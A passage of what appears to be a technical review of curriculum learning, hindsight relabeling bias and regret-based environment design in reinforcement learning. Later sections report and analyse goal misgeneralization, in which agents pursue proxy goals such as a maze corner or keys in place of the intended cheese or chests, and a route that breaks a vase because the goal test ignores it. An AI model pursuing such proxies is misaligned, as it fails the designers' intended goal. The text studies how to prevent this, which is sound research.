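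Some teachers instead favor tasks that are novel or hard to predict. Such a teacher could keep choosing a maze that contains a screen of random static, because the student never learns to predict the next image. The usual remedy is to choose tasks by learning progress, which the static doesn't produce because the prediction error never falls. The closest test in these experiments is a harder set of tracks from Portelas and colleagues, where two of the twelve settings changed only the color of the ground. ALP-GMM still reached 80% mastery, compared with 68% for a hand-made curriculum, and beat uniform sampling. But color did not affect the reward, so this shows only that the teacher can handle superficial variety. A task with random rewards would be a harder test.

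A teacher's choice of tasks can also give the student the wrong odds. Suppose a key is behind the left door in 80% of mazes and behind the right door in the rest, and the student can't see which. A teacher that selects more of the mazes the student fails could make the two kinds equally common in training, and the student would then have no reason to try the left door first. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) proves that such shifts can produce worse policies, and reports experiments in which performance fell severely.

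### The right difficulty but the wrong task

A task can be learnable and not depend on luck, yet still be useless to the designer. Suppose a student succeeds half the time at each of two tasks, gathering flowers and making a wooden pickaxe. Both tasks have a learnability of 0.25, but only the pickaxe helps if the designer wants the student to build a furnace.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) gives three conditions under which choosing the task with the most expected progress is certain to be the best policy. All tasks must matter equally, practice on one must not affect performance on another, and practice now must not change how well the student learns later. A designer with a single target violates the first condition, and a curriculum is meant to violate the other two.

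Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured how the relevance of self-play to the target task affected training by changing how often the maze's light was on at the start of self-play. In the target task, the light was always off at the start. When the light was usually on at the start of self-play and Bob had to undo Alice's actions, he often had to turn it back on, which was good practice for the target. When he had to repeat her actions instead, he seldom practised turning it on, and self-play helped little. The results were reversed when the light was usually off at the start of self-play. The difficulty of the tasks adapted to Bob in every case, but self-play greatly shortened training only when its tasks resembled the target.

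One fix is to include the target in the score. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores a task by both its learnability and its similarity to learnable tasks from the target set. According to Rutherford and colleagues, this combined score outperforms learnability alone when the designer can specify that set.

Similarity can miss a prerequisite that looks nothing like the target, so Pappalardo and colleagues asked a language model which tasks lead to which. They used 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game with gathering, crafting and fighting. Before training, the model rated how much learning each goal would help with others. The teacher then scores each goal as

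|progress|^ρ × (importance + α × usefulness for other goals)

where ρ and α are adjustable constants. Usefulness can pass through several goals. If the model rates the link from 16 to 32 pieces of wood at 0.8 and the link from 32 to 64 at 0.9, then 16 pieces count as 0.72 useful for a target of 64, before a discount for the length of the chain. The teacher also reserves 10% of practice for goals that the student rarely achieves but that the model's ratings suggest it is ready to learn.

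The table shows average success over five runs, after about 1.5 billion steps.

| Target | Practice on the target only | Learning progress | Learning progress plus the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the ratings sped up learning but did not improve final performance. Most of the benefit came from the usefulness ratings. No method without them ever succeeded at the wood or furnace target. The readiness ratings had less consistent effects.

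The plain learning-progress teacher was a weak baseline in this test. Because only the target had any importance, the teacher could adjust only how often the student practised it, and drew all other goals equally often. The gap therefore measures the value of knowing which goals lead to the target, and a designer could also supply that knowledge by hand. The ratings apparently don't need to be very accurate, since some benefit remained when the team shuffled the goals in the usefulness network. In the successful shuffled runs on the dungeon and furnace targets, however, the network still happened to favor an important prerequisite.

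When all 256 goals mattered equally, the teacher that used learning progress alone did much better, beating both uniform sampling and a teacher that favored intermediate difficulty. Adding the model's ratings sped up early learning somewhat, but gave a lasting advantage (average success of 31.3% compared with 25.5%) only when the student could use behavior it had learned for one goal while pursuing another.

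## Proofs about relabeling: when reached goals mislead

Andrychowicz and colleagues justified relabeling on the ground, described earlier, that the goal doesn't change how the environment responds to an action. In symbols, each record contains a next state s′ that the environment drew from P(s′ | s, a), the probability of s′ after action a in state s, and the goal g does not appear in that expression. The DQN target

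y = r_g(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

therefore has the right average for every goal, where r_g is the reward under goal g. This holds only if the choice of g doesn't depend on s′. HER chooses g from the states that came after s, so its choice does depend on s′. In a random environment, the records that carry a goal G are then disproportionately those in which chance led to G.

### A gamble that looks certain

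An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. A risky action reaches G 10% of the time, and a safe action reaches it 50% of the time. The agent has tried the risky action 1,000 times while aiming at other goals. It landed on G in 100 of those attempts, and relabeling stores only these 100 with G as the goal.

The agent has also tried the safe action 100 times while aiming at G. This gives 50 successes and 50 failures under the original goal, and relabeling adds a second copy of each success.

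| Action | Records for goal G | Successes | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Safe | 150 | 100 | 67% | 50% |

The data rank the risky action first, although every record in the buffer is accurate. This is hindsight bias.

Further practice can reduce the error. If the agent tries the risky action while aiming at G, its failures enter the buffer under G, and after about 63 attempts the safe action ranks first again. But an agent with thousands of goals rarely aims at any particular one, and an agent that learns from a fixed dataset never collects the missing failures.

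It also helps to rerun the agent on the substitute goal, as Kirtania and colleagues did with language agents, because the second outcome played no part in choosing the goal. Relabeling raised the share of passing runs in their data from 50% to about 66%, and they argue that the remaining failures are enough to prevent overconfidence. But the overall share of failures is not a sufficient check. In the example above, 20% of the records for G are failures, but none involve the risky action.

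### When relabeling is provably sound

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER's updates are correct on average in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Each action in a given state then has only one possible next state, so knowing which goal the agent later reached adds no information about the action's result. Random exploration doesn't bias the updates either, because the buffer records the action the agent actually took. This helps explain why HER worked so well on simulated robot arms. The theorem shows that relabeling doesn't bias a neural network's estimates, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will find the best policy.

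They also proved that the bias occurs in random environments. They took an arbitrary environment with finitely many states and added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the episode. Each time the agent takes this action, HER records it as a good way to reach whichever state the agent landed in. Any values that HER's updates settle on must overestimate this action for every goal. In an experiment with continuous states, HER failed to learn when this action was available, while the same kind of learner without relabeling succeeded.

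### Correcting the odds

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, worked out the size of the distortion. Leaving out the original goal and the number of steps remaining, their formula is

P(s′ | s, a, G) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(G | s′) / P(G | s, a)

where P(G | …) is the chance that HER will pick G as the substitute goal. For the risky action, HER picks G every time the attempt succeeds and 10% of the time overall. The ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, which turns a 10% chance of success into an apparent 100%. For a failed attempt the ratio is zero. An earlier correction, called BHER, assumed that the next state is independent of the goal once the state and action are known. Schramm and colleagues argue that its derivation is wrong for this reason, since HER's way of choosing goals breaks the assumption.

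Giving successes less weight can't restore failures that are missing from the data. USHER therefore draws a fraction α of the substitute goals at random from all possible goals, regardless of the outcome, and weights each record by

W = P(G | s, a) / [ α P(G | s, a) + (1 − α) P(G | s′) ]

With α = ½, successes make up 55% of the risky action's records for G. Each success gets a weight of about 0.18 and each failure a weight of 2, so the weighted success rate is 0.55 × 0.18, or about 10%, which is the true rate. Schramm and colleagues prove that this weighting removes the bias in general, given unlimited data, correct probabilities and a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next.

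In practice, a network has to estimate these probabilities, and large weights make learning unstable. The team therefore limited the weights and found that a range of about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. Within that range, one record can count at most 1.7 times as much as another, but the risky action requires a ratio of 11. The practical algorithm would therefore leave much of the bias uncorrected in an example this extreme, though the team found that somewhat looser limits made the remaining bias negligible in most of its environments.

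The experiments still show clear benefits from USHER. In a simulated driving task, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER waited for it to change. On a grid with a short route through an area that stopped the robot 75% of the time, HER took the short route and USHER took a longer, safe one. A simulated robot that threw a ball in occasional wind hit its target 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. USHER did better even though the wind was hidden from the robot and stayed fixed throughout each episode, which violates an assumption of the proof. On a physical wheeled robot with an obstructed shortcut, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4 of 10, too few trials to show which method is better. USHER matched HER on the deterministic Fetch tasks but needed about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

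Other methods avoid the selection problem. Blier and Ollivier's δ-DQN raises the value of whatever goal the current state satisfies, then passes value backward using a goal drawn independently of the episode. It is unbiased even in random environments, but its estimates are noisier. It also failed at pushing a box with the Fetch arm, a task HER can learn.

*Learning everything at once* is another option when the list of goals is short enough. LEO, the method in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, uses one network to output values for every goal and updates all of them from each step. In the example, all 1,000 risky attempts would count toward G, including the 900 failures, so this form of hindsight bias should not arise, though the paper doesn't test this. With 512 goals, LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, and 264 times faster than relabeling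 each step 512 times.

### Bias from counting several steps

Some versions of relabeling can mislead an agent even in a deterministic environment. Ordinary HER passes value back one step at a time, which is slow, so some methods add up the rewards from several recorded steps. Suppose a robot moves next to its goal, wanders for nine steps and then reaches it. A ten-step target undervalues the first move because it includes the wandering, although a better policy would have gone straight to the goal.

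Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, divide this error into two parts. *Shooting bias* builds up on the way to the goal. *Shifting bias* builds up in the value of the goal state, where the agent has to remain, and then spreads back to earlier states. To reduce shooting bias, they train the value estimate toward the upper part of the range of recorded targets, since a high target often comes from a better sequence of actions. To reduce shifting bias, they stop summing rewards at the first state that satisfies the goal.

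On eight simulated tasks, with targets of seven or ten steps, the method had a higher success rate than HER on four and the same rate on the others. These results are experimental and do not prove that the bias disappears. In the largest grid world, some runs succeeded more than 95% of the time and others about 30%. The method also relies on the environment being deterministic. In a random environment, a high target may only reflect luck, and favoring it could make hindsight bias worse.

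### Lucky routes in fixed datasets

The problem is most persistent when the agent can't collect new data. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn only from recorded episodes and whose training goals include later states from the same episode. Its hardest mazes contain two teleporters, each sending the agent to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end (*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, 2026). Because a teleporter happened to help in some recordings, it looks like a reliable shortcut, an error that Bae and colleagues call a *path mirage*.

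Across five datasets from these mazes, Bae and colleagues' method succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 2% to 53% for seven earlier methods. It finds places where recorded futures diverge, uses them as waypoints, and judges a route by all the branches that might follow, so it avoids a waypoint if one branch leads to a dead end. Replacing this rule with an ordinary distance estimate reduced success from 91% to 44%.

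In another test, the team varied the number of teleporters and collected new data with the same procedure. When trained on recordings of complete routes, an earlier method called HIQL succeeded much less often as teleporters were added. The maze's randomness therefore caused the drop, but relabeling may not explain all of it, because errors in long-range value estimates also contribute.

### Which goal should an episode get?

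HER relabels experience with a goal the agent reached. This doesn't work for tasks such as "run fast while using little energy", which an agent can do more or less well. In *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) derive a general relabeling method from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from an agent's behavior what reward it was trying to maximize.

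Let R_g(τ) be the total reward that trajectory τ earns on task g, and let p(g) be how often the designer wants task g to occur. The derivation starts from an ideal dataset in which each task g occurs with frequency p(g), and the probability of a trajectory given the task is proportional to exp(R_g(τ)) times the probability of its transitions. Dividing by a constant Z(g) makes the probabilities for each task add up to one. Z(g) is large for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get.

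The trajectories already exist, so only their labels can change. Let q(g | τ) be the probability of giving trajectory τ the label g. The labels that bring the data closest to the ideal, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, maximize

Σ q(g | τ) [ R_g(τ) + log p(g) − log Z(g) − log q(g | τ) ]

where the sum runs over all tasks. The transition probabilities have dropped out because they are the same for every goal. Maximizing this expression, with the label probabilities adding up to one, gives

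q(g | τ) ∝ p(g) exp[ R_g(τ) − log Z(g) ]

This is also the formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses to infer which task an agent was pursuing.

The term log Z(g) corrects for difficulty. Suppose there are two equally common tasks and two episodes, and Z is estimated from the average of exp(R_g) over those episodes:

| Episode | Reward on easy task | Reward on hard task | Label by highest reward | Chance of the "hard" label with the correction |
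|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | Easy | 89% |
| B | 12 | 1 | Easy | 5% |

Without the correction, both episodes train the easy task and the agent learns nothing about the hard one. Episode A is the weaker attempt at the easy task but the better attempt at the hard one, so the correction usually assigns it to the hard task. Eysenbach and colleagues tested the correction by adding a constant to one task's reward in a simulated running environment. The uncorrected method gave too many episodes that task's label and performed worse, while the corrected method was unaffected.

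HER's rule of using the final state as the goal is a special case of the formula. If the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere but the goal and zero otherwise, the formula puts all the probability on the state where the episode ended. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

They also prove that the best labels bring the data at least as close to the ideal as the original labels did, because keeping the original labels is one of the options. But this doesn't show that a policy trained on the relabeled data will succeed more often. It doesn't rule out hindsight bias either, since HER satisfies the formula and still overvalues gambles. In experiments on six goal-reaching tasks, the method learned at least as fast as the alternatives, and it was the only one that made progress on much sparser versions of two of those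 tasks.

### Does relabeling teach unintended goals?

Suppose a robot is told to reach the exit but goes to the north-east corner. Relabeling does not directly train this behavior, because the relabeled record gives the corner as the goal. If the agent kept a separate table of values for each goal, records about the corner could not change its values for the exit. A neural network shares parameters across goals, so those records could affect its values for the exit too. The risk is probably greater when the agent learns only by imitating relabeled episodes, as in the flight-booking example. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) also points out this weakness.

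Hindsight bias is a different failure from having the wrong goal, though it can look like one. The car that ran the red light was heading for its assigned destination and had overestimated its chance of getting there. Correcting the estimates fixed the behavior without changing the reward or the destination. However, these experiments can't rule out proxy goals because they were not designed to detect them.

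Relabeling also changes how often each goal appears in training. In Wu and Chen's equations, the objective averages over the designer's goals, but the training loss averages over relabeled ones. This mismatch would be harmless for a network with unlimited capacity and data, because the best route to the exit doesn't depend on how often the agent practises reaching the corner.

LEO improved performance on many hard goals in Craftax but often did worse than other methods on easy ones, probably because one network with limited capacity had to serve all 512 goals at once. Adding a second network that focused on the commanded goal largely solved this. Training on too many other goals made the agent less competent at some goals, but there was no sign that it pursued the wrong ones.

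A more serious problem arises when the goal test leaves out a constraint. Lei and colleagues show that, when the reward depends only on being at the goal and the agent stays there once it arrives, an action's value is proportional to the discounted probability of reaching the goal, so nothing else about the route matters. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and breaks a vase, while another takes 12 steps and leaves it intact. With a discount factor of 0.98, their values are in the ratio 0.82 to 0.78, so the agent learns to take the route that breaks the vase. It would learn the same thing without relabeling if the original reward also ignored the vase.

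Relabeling adds a new problem only when the original test includes a constraint that the substitute test omits. Even then, the omission is harmless if the best way to reach the substitute goal already satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the designer can keep the constraint in one of two ways:

- Include it in the goal, so that the episode's label becomes "reach this place with the vase broken" and the agent can still learn that "with the vase intact" is a different goal.
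- Include it in the reward and recompute it for every relabeled record. In the example, a discounted penalty of more than about 0.03 for breaking the vase makes the longer route better.

The second option fits the theory of relabeling without changes, because the environment still responds to actions in the same way. Eysenbach and colleagues did something similar with a simulated walker, whose tasks combined speed and posture with a penalty for effort. Both options require records of whether the agent violated the constraint. If the state contains only the robot's position, for example, relabeling cannot determine that the vase broke.

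## Teachers that seek the student's worst failures: theorems and tests on keeping the intended goal

An agent that has learned to run to the end of a level, when its designer wanted it to collect a coin, does well on nearly every training level. A teacher that chooses levels by difficulty may never show it the few where the mistake matters. Some teachers instead look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. The proof about goal misgeneralization mentioned in the first section concerns these teachers.

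### Impossible levels and regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named the general problem *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The designer supplies an environment with some free settings, such as wall positions in a maze, and an algorithm chooses those settings to suit the student's current policy. The designer has to specify which levels are possible, but not how often each one occurs.

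Uniform sampling, which this literature calls *domain randomization*, rarely produces anything as structured as a maze. A teacher could instead look for levels that minimize the student's return, to make the student robust to the worst case, but the surest way to keep the return at zero is to wall off the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested return-minimizing teachers in a game where a mouse looks for cheese. With most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels these teachers stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The students did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received any reward to learn from.

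A teacher that maximizes regret has no reason to build such levels, as these invented numbers show:

| Level | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour that the student misses | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long detour that the student misses | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A return-minimizing teacher rates the last three levels equally, while a regret-maximizing teacher chooses the short detour, the easiest level that the student fails.

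A student that minimizes the regret such a teacher can find follows a rule called *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 for decisions with unknown probabilities.

### PAIRED: a second student to measure regret

Regret depends on the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second student. In their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), the *protagonist* is the agent that the designer wants to train, and the *antagonist* practises on the same levels. The teacher is a third network. It builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. Both students attempt the maze several times, and the algorithm computes

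estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

If the antagonist's best attempt earns 0.8 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the estimate is 0.6. Training adjusts the teacher and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it. When quicker solutions earn more, the teacher gets the highest reward for the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. Alice's reward in asymmetric self-play had a similar effect, but she could only set tasks within an existing environment.

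The paper proves that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof also requires that the teacher and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. They then act as one player whose gain equals the protagonist's loss, and the standard theorem for two-player zero-sum games gives the result. Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

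Another theorem shows that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax regret policy will too. This holds if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group. Discounting can violate this condition. If reaching a nearby goal returns 0.9, reaching a distant one returns 0.2 and failing returns 0, the successes differ by 0.7 but the gap is only 0.2. A policy that failed to reach the distant goal would have a regret of only 0.2 there.

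The mazes that PAIRED built became gradually more complex. The team then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes, with 50 trials per maze. On two of the hardest, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with a return-minimizing teacher succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded.

The second student, called the antagonist, can also make the teacher's reward misleading. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that PAIRED often generated simple car-racing tracks that happened to favor the antagonist. The teacher was rewarded for the difference between the two students' scores, even though the tracks were not challenging.

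### Replaying and editing levels

Another approach is to let a random generator produce levels and keep the useful ones. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score each level by how far the student's value estimates were from the returns it then observed. Large errors suggest that the student still has something to learn there. Their method, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), alternates between new levels and old ones, and chooses an old level with probability

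P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale

P_score depends on the level's rank. In the simplest setting, the second-ranked level is half as likely to be chosen as the top one, and the third-ranked level is a third as likely. P_stale favors levels the student has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. PLR significantly improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark.

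PLR had no theoretical guarantee at first. Jiang and colleagues supplied one by replacing its score with an estimate of regret and treating the random generator as a second teacher. If a fraction p of training levels come from the regret-maximizing teacher and the rest are random, then at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is within

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

of the best achievable. For returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.9, this is 0.2. The gap disappears when p = 1, so the student should learn only from replayed levels and play new ones only to give them a score. In their experiments, this version, robust PLR, also did better than the original on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks, despite learning from less data.

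A random generator rarely produces the complex levels that a skilled student needs. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which instead makes small random changes, such as adding or removing a wall, to levels the student has just practised on, and keeps the results with high estimated regret. This works if similar levels have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built increasingly intricate mazes. On much larger mazes than any in training, its students succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust PLR, and the other methods failed. With a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times as much as robust PLR.

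### Coins, cheese and keys

These methods aim to make agents competent in unfamiliar levels. If an agent has the wrong goal, that competence lets it do more damage.

In CoinRun, the Procgen coin game from the first section, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected them anywhere.

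In the other games, Langosco and colleagues found other proxies:

- A mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese vary within a small area around the corner did not fix this. The area had to be quite large before the mouse stopped relying on location.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the color and not the shape. Nothing in training had indicated which of the two mattered.
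- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

The team infers each goal from behavior, and more than one goal can fit the same behavior. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further tests favored "move right". Their formal definition requires low reward in the new situation and behavior that some goal explains better than the assumption that the agent has no goal.

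### Why rare levels fail to correct the agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned these examples into a general problem. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy loses more than C of the true return. For a mouse that should find cheese but may have learned to go to the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most other mazes are distinguishing.

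Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Ordinary training only approximately maximizes the average return over the training levels, so suppose it stops at a policy within ε of the best average. Theorem 1 shows that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and falls more than βC short of the best return after deployment.

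Suppose that 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and the tolerance ε is 2%. Consider a mouse that always goes to the corner:

- In 99% of the mazes, it finds the cheese as fast as possible and loses nothing.
- In the other 1%, it loses at most 1, the highest possible return.
- Its average loss is therefore at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is within the tolerance of 0.02.

Training can therefore end with this policy. The mouse loses more than 0.8 on average if C is 0.8 and every maze after deployment is distinguishing. If 5% of the training mazes had been distinguishing, it would have lost more than 0.04 on average in training, which exceeds the tolerance, so training could not have ended with this policy.

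The theorem shows only that this failure is possible. A policy that finds the cheese everywhere is also within the tolerance, and which policy training produces depends on which one the network learns more easily.

### Why maximizing regret rules the failure out

Theorem 2 concerns a student that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, against a teacher that can choose any mixture of levels. The proof is short:

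1. The student sees the whole maze, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, which means that the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
2. A student within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture the teacher could choose.
3. The mixture of levels after deployment is one of those mixtures. Regret is the shortfall from the best return, so the student is within ε of the best return there.

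The mouse that always goes to the corner can't satisfy this condition, because the teacher would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In those mazes the mouse's regret is more than 0.8, far above the tolerance of 0.02. The argument doesn't depend on the share α, because the teacher can choose a rare level as often as a common one.

The guarantee weakens gradually if the teacher is imperfect. If the teacher always finds a mixture whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the student's return is within 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 of the best. The paper also proves the converse, that any policy within ε of optimal on every mixture of levels must be of this kind.

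Besides near-ideal training, the theorem also requires a teacher that can produce distinguishing levels, such as ones with the coin away from the end. But the designer doesn't have to know in advance what the proxy is or which levels would expose it, which is an advantage over placing coins by hand.

The reward must also be correct in those levels. This is hard to ensure, because designers are least likely to have checked the reward in situations they rarely see. If the program rewards the agent for touching the wall at the end, a regret-maximizing teacher will train it to touch the wall more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such corner cases.

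### Three grid worlds

The same paper tests the theory in three simulated mazes, each 13 squares on a side. The last column shows the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed before its agents pursued the true goal.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
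| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but kept pursuing the proxy on levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had not simply become incompetent.

The team compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL, and measured regret in two ways. The realistic estimate was the student's highest return so far on a level minus its current average return. The "oracle" version used the exact best possible return instead, which is feasible to calculate only in simple environments like these.

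In most cases, the regret-based teachers selected distinguishing levels much more often than chance, and their students pursued the true goal even when these levels were too rare for domain randomization to work. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Every other regret-based method eventually failed as distinguishing levels became rarer, and robust PLR with the realistic estimate was generally the least robust. Maps of success by cheese position also showed that some agents still missed the cheese in certain places.

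Regret-based training took about twice as long, because the teacher needs extra episodes to score levels. But extra practice alone does not explain the advantage. On Cheese on a Dish, the team trained agents on random levels for up to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, misgeneralization gradually disappeared, as one would expect from Theorem 1 if longer training reduces ε. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps on random levels still reduced misgeneralization less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

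In the experiments, a teacher's success also depended on which levels it could reach. In the main tests, ACCEL's edits could move walls but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, so ACCEL could only copy and vary distinguishing levels that the generator had already produced. When the training distribution contained no such levels, ACCEL failed to prevent misgeneralization. When edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented it even without those levels in the training distribution.

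The results also depend on how the agent perceives the maze. To make the dish more prominent, the team repeated its position six times in the agent's input. When the dish appeared only once, like the cheese, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. The 1% and 10% thresholds are therefore specific to these environments and networks, and 2% was enough in CoinRun.

### When the teacher misjudges regret

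In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate depends on the best return the student has already achieved, and a student that spends its time collecting keys rarely does well on a level with few chests. Suppose the best possible return is about 3 on each of these two levels:

| Level | Best return so far | Current average | Estimated regret | True regret |
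|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The teacher would choose the first level, although the second has much higher regret. ACCEL's ability to copy levels probably made this worse, since it could fill its store with more of the wrong levels. The problem disappeared with the oracle.

Rutherford and colleagues found that common regret estimates are unreliable more generally. They compared two estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, grouping the levels by how often the agent succeeded. One estimate, *maximum Monte Carlo*, subtracts the return that the agent's value function predicts from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. It had no correlation with learnability, the score p(1 − p) from the section on task difficulty, and rose slightly with the success rate. The other, *positive value loss*,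 averages the amounts by which the agent did better than its value function predicted. It was weakly correlated with learnability but so noisy that it often favored levels the agent had already mastered. They suspect that an agent with a limited view can't predict its own returns well. Exact regret worked well where they could calculate it, so the problem lies in the estimates, not the theory.

These estimates remain in use. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses PLR's rule for choosing levels and calls the same two estimates the typical scores. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) calls the step-by-step error in the value estimate a simple and effective score. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

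Rutherford and colleagues recommend choosing levels by learnability instead, but this could miss goal misgeneralization. If an agent never gets the coin when the coin is off the agent's usual path, its success rate on those levels is zero. Their learnability is then also zero, as it is for an impossible level, even though the true regret is close to its maximum. These levels would score slightly higher if the agent sometimes touched the coin by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability-based teachers in this context.

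### When learning stagnates

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on the student seeing the whole level. If the student can't see all of it, some regret may be impossible to remove, and a teacher that maximizes regret can keep choosing levels where that regret remains.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues describe this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). In their example, a teacher chooses between ordinary mazes and T-shaped corridors in which the goal is on the left or the right, and the student can't see which. In a corridor, success earns 1 and failure −1. The best student can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is never above 0.9. The teacher therefore keeps choosing corridors, even when the student has nothing left to learn from them. A student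 that guesses in corridors and fails every maze still satisfies minimax regret, because its worst-case regret would be 1 even if it solved the mazes.

The same gap affects the guarantee about goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to students with a limited view by adding a term to the tolerance. This term is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that no policy could avoid after deployment. If the student faces only ordinary mazes after deployment and could in principle solve them all, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. That is more than a student can lose in any maze, so the theorem no longer rules out a student that ignores the cheese.

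Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi, which solves a series of games. Once the student reaches minimax regret against the first teacher, ReMiDi freezes the student's behavior in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen by that teacher. A new teacher then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and the process repeats. They prove that each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never worsens the highest regret among the levels not yet chosen.

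In one test, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The teacher could show or hide the answer, and levels with a hidden answer carried ten times the reward. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels, where its student could only guess. That student did poorly even when the answer was visible. The ReMiDi student did as well as the Robust PLR student on hidden levels and always chose correctly on visible ones. ReMiDi also scored higher on four simulated walking robots when the teacher could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required guessing an unobservable action.

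Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to cause stagnation, and they report that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Inaccurate regret estimates may have hidden the problem so far, because they make a teacher less likely to settle on the levels with the highest regret. The team therefore expects stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve. Using ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, and this is rarely possible outside small simulations.

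## Long runs that invent their own environments: POET and later systems

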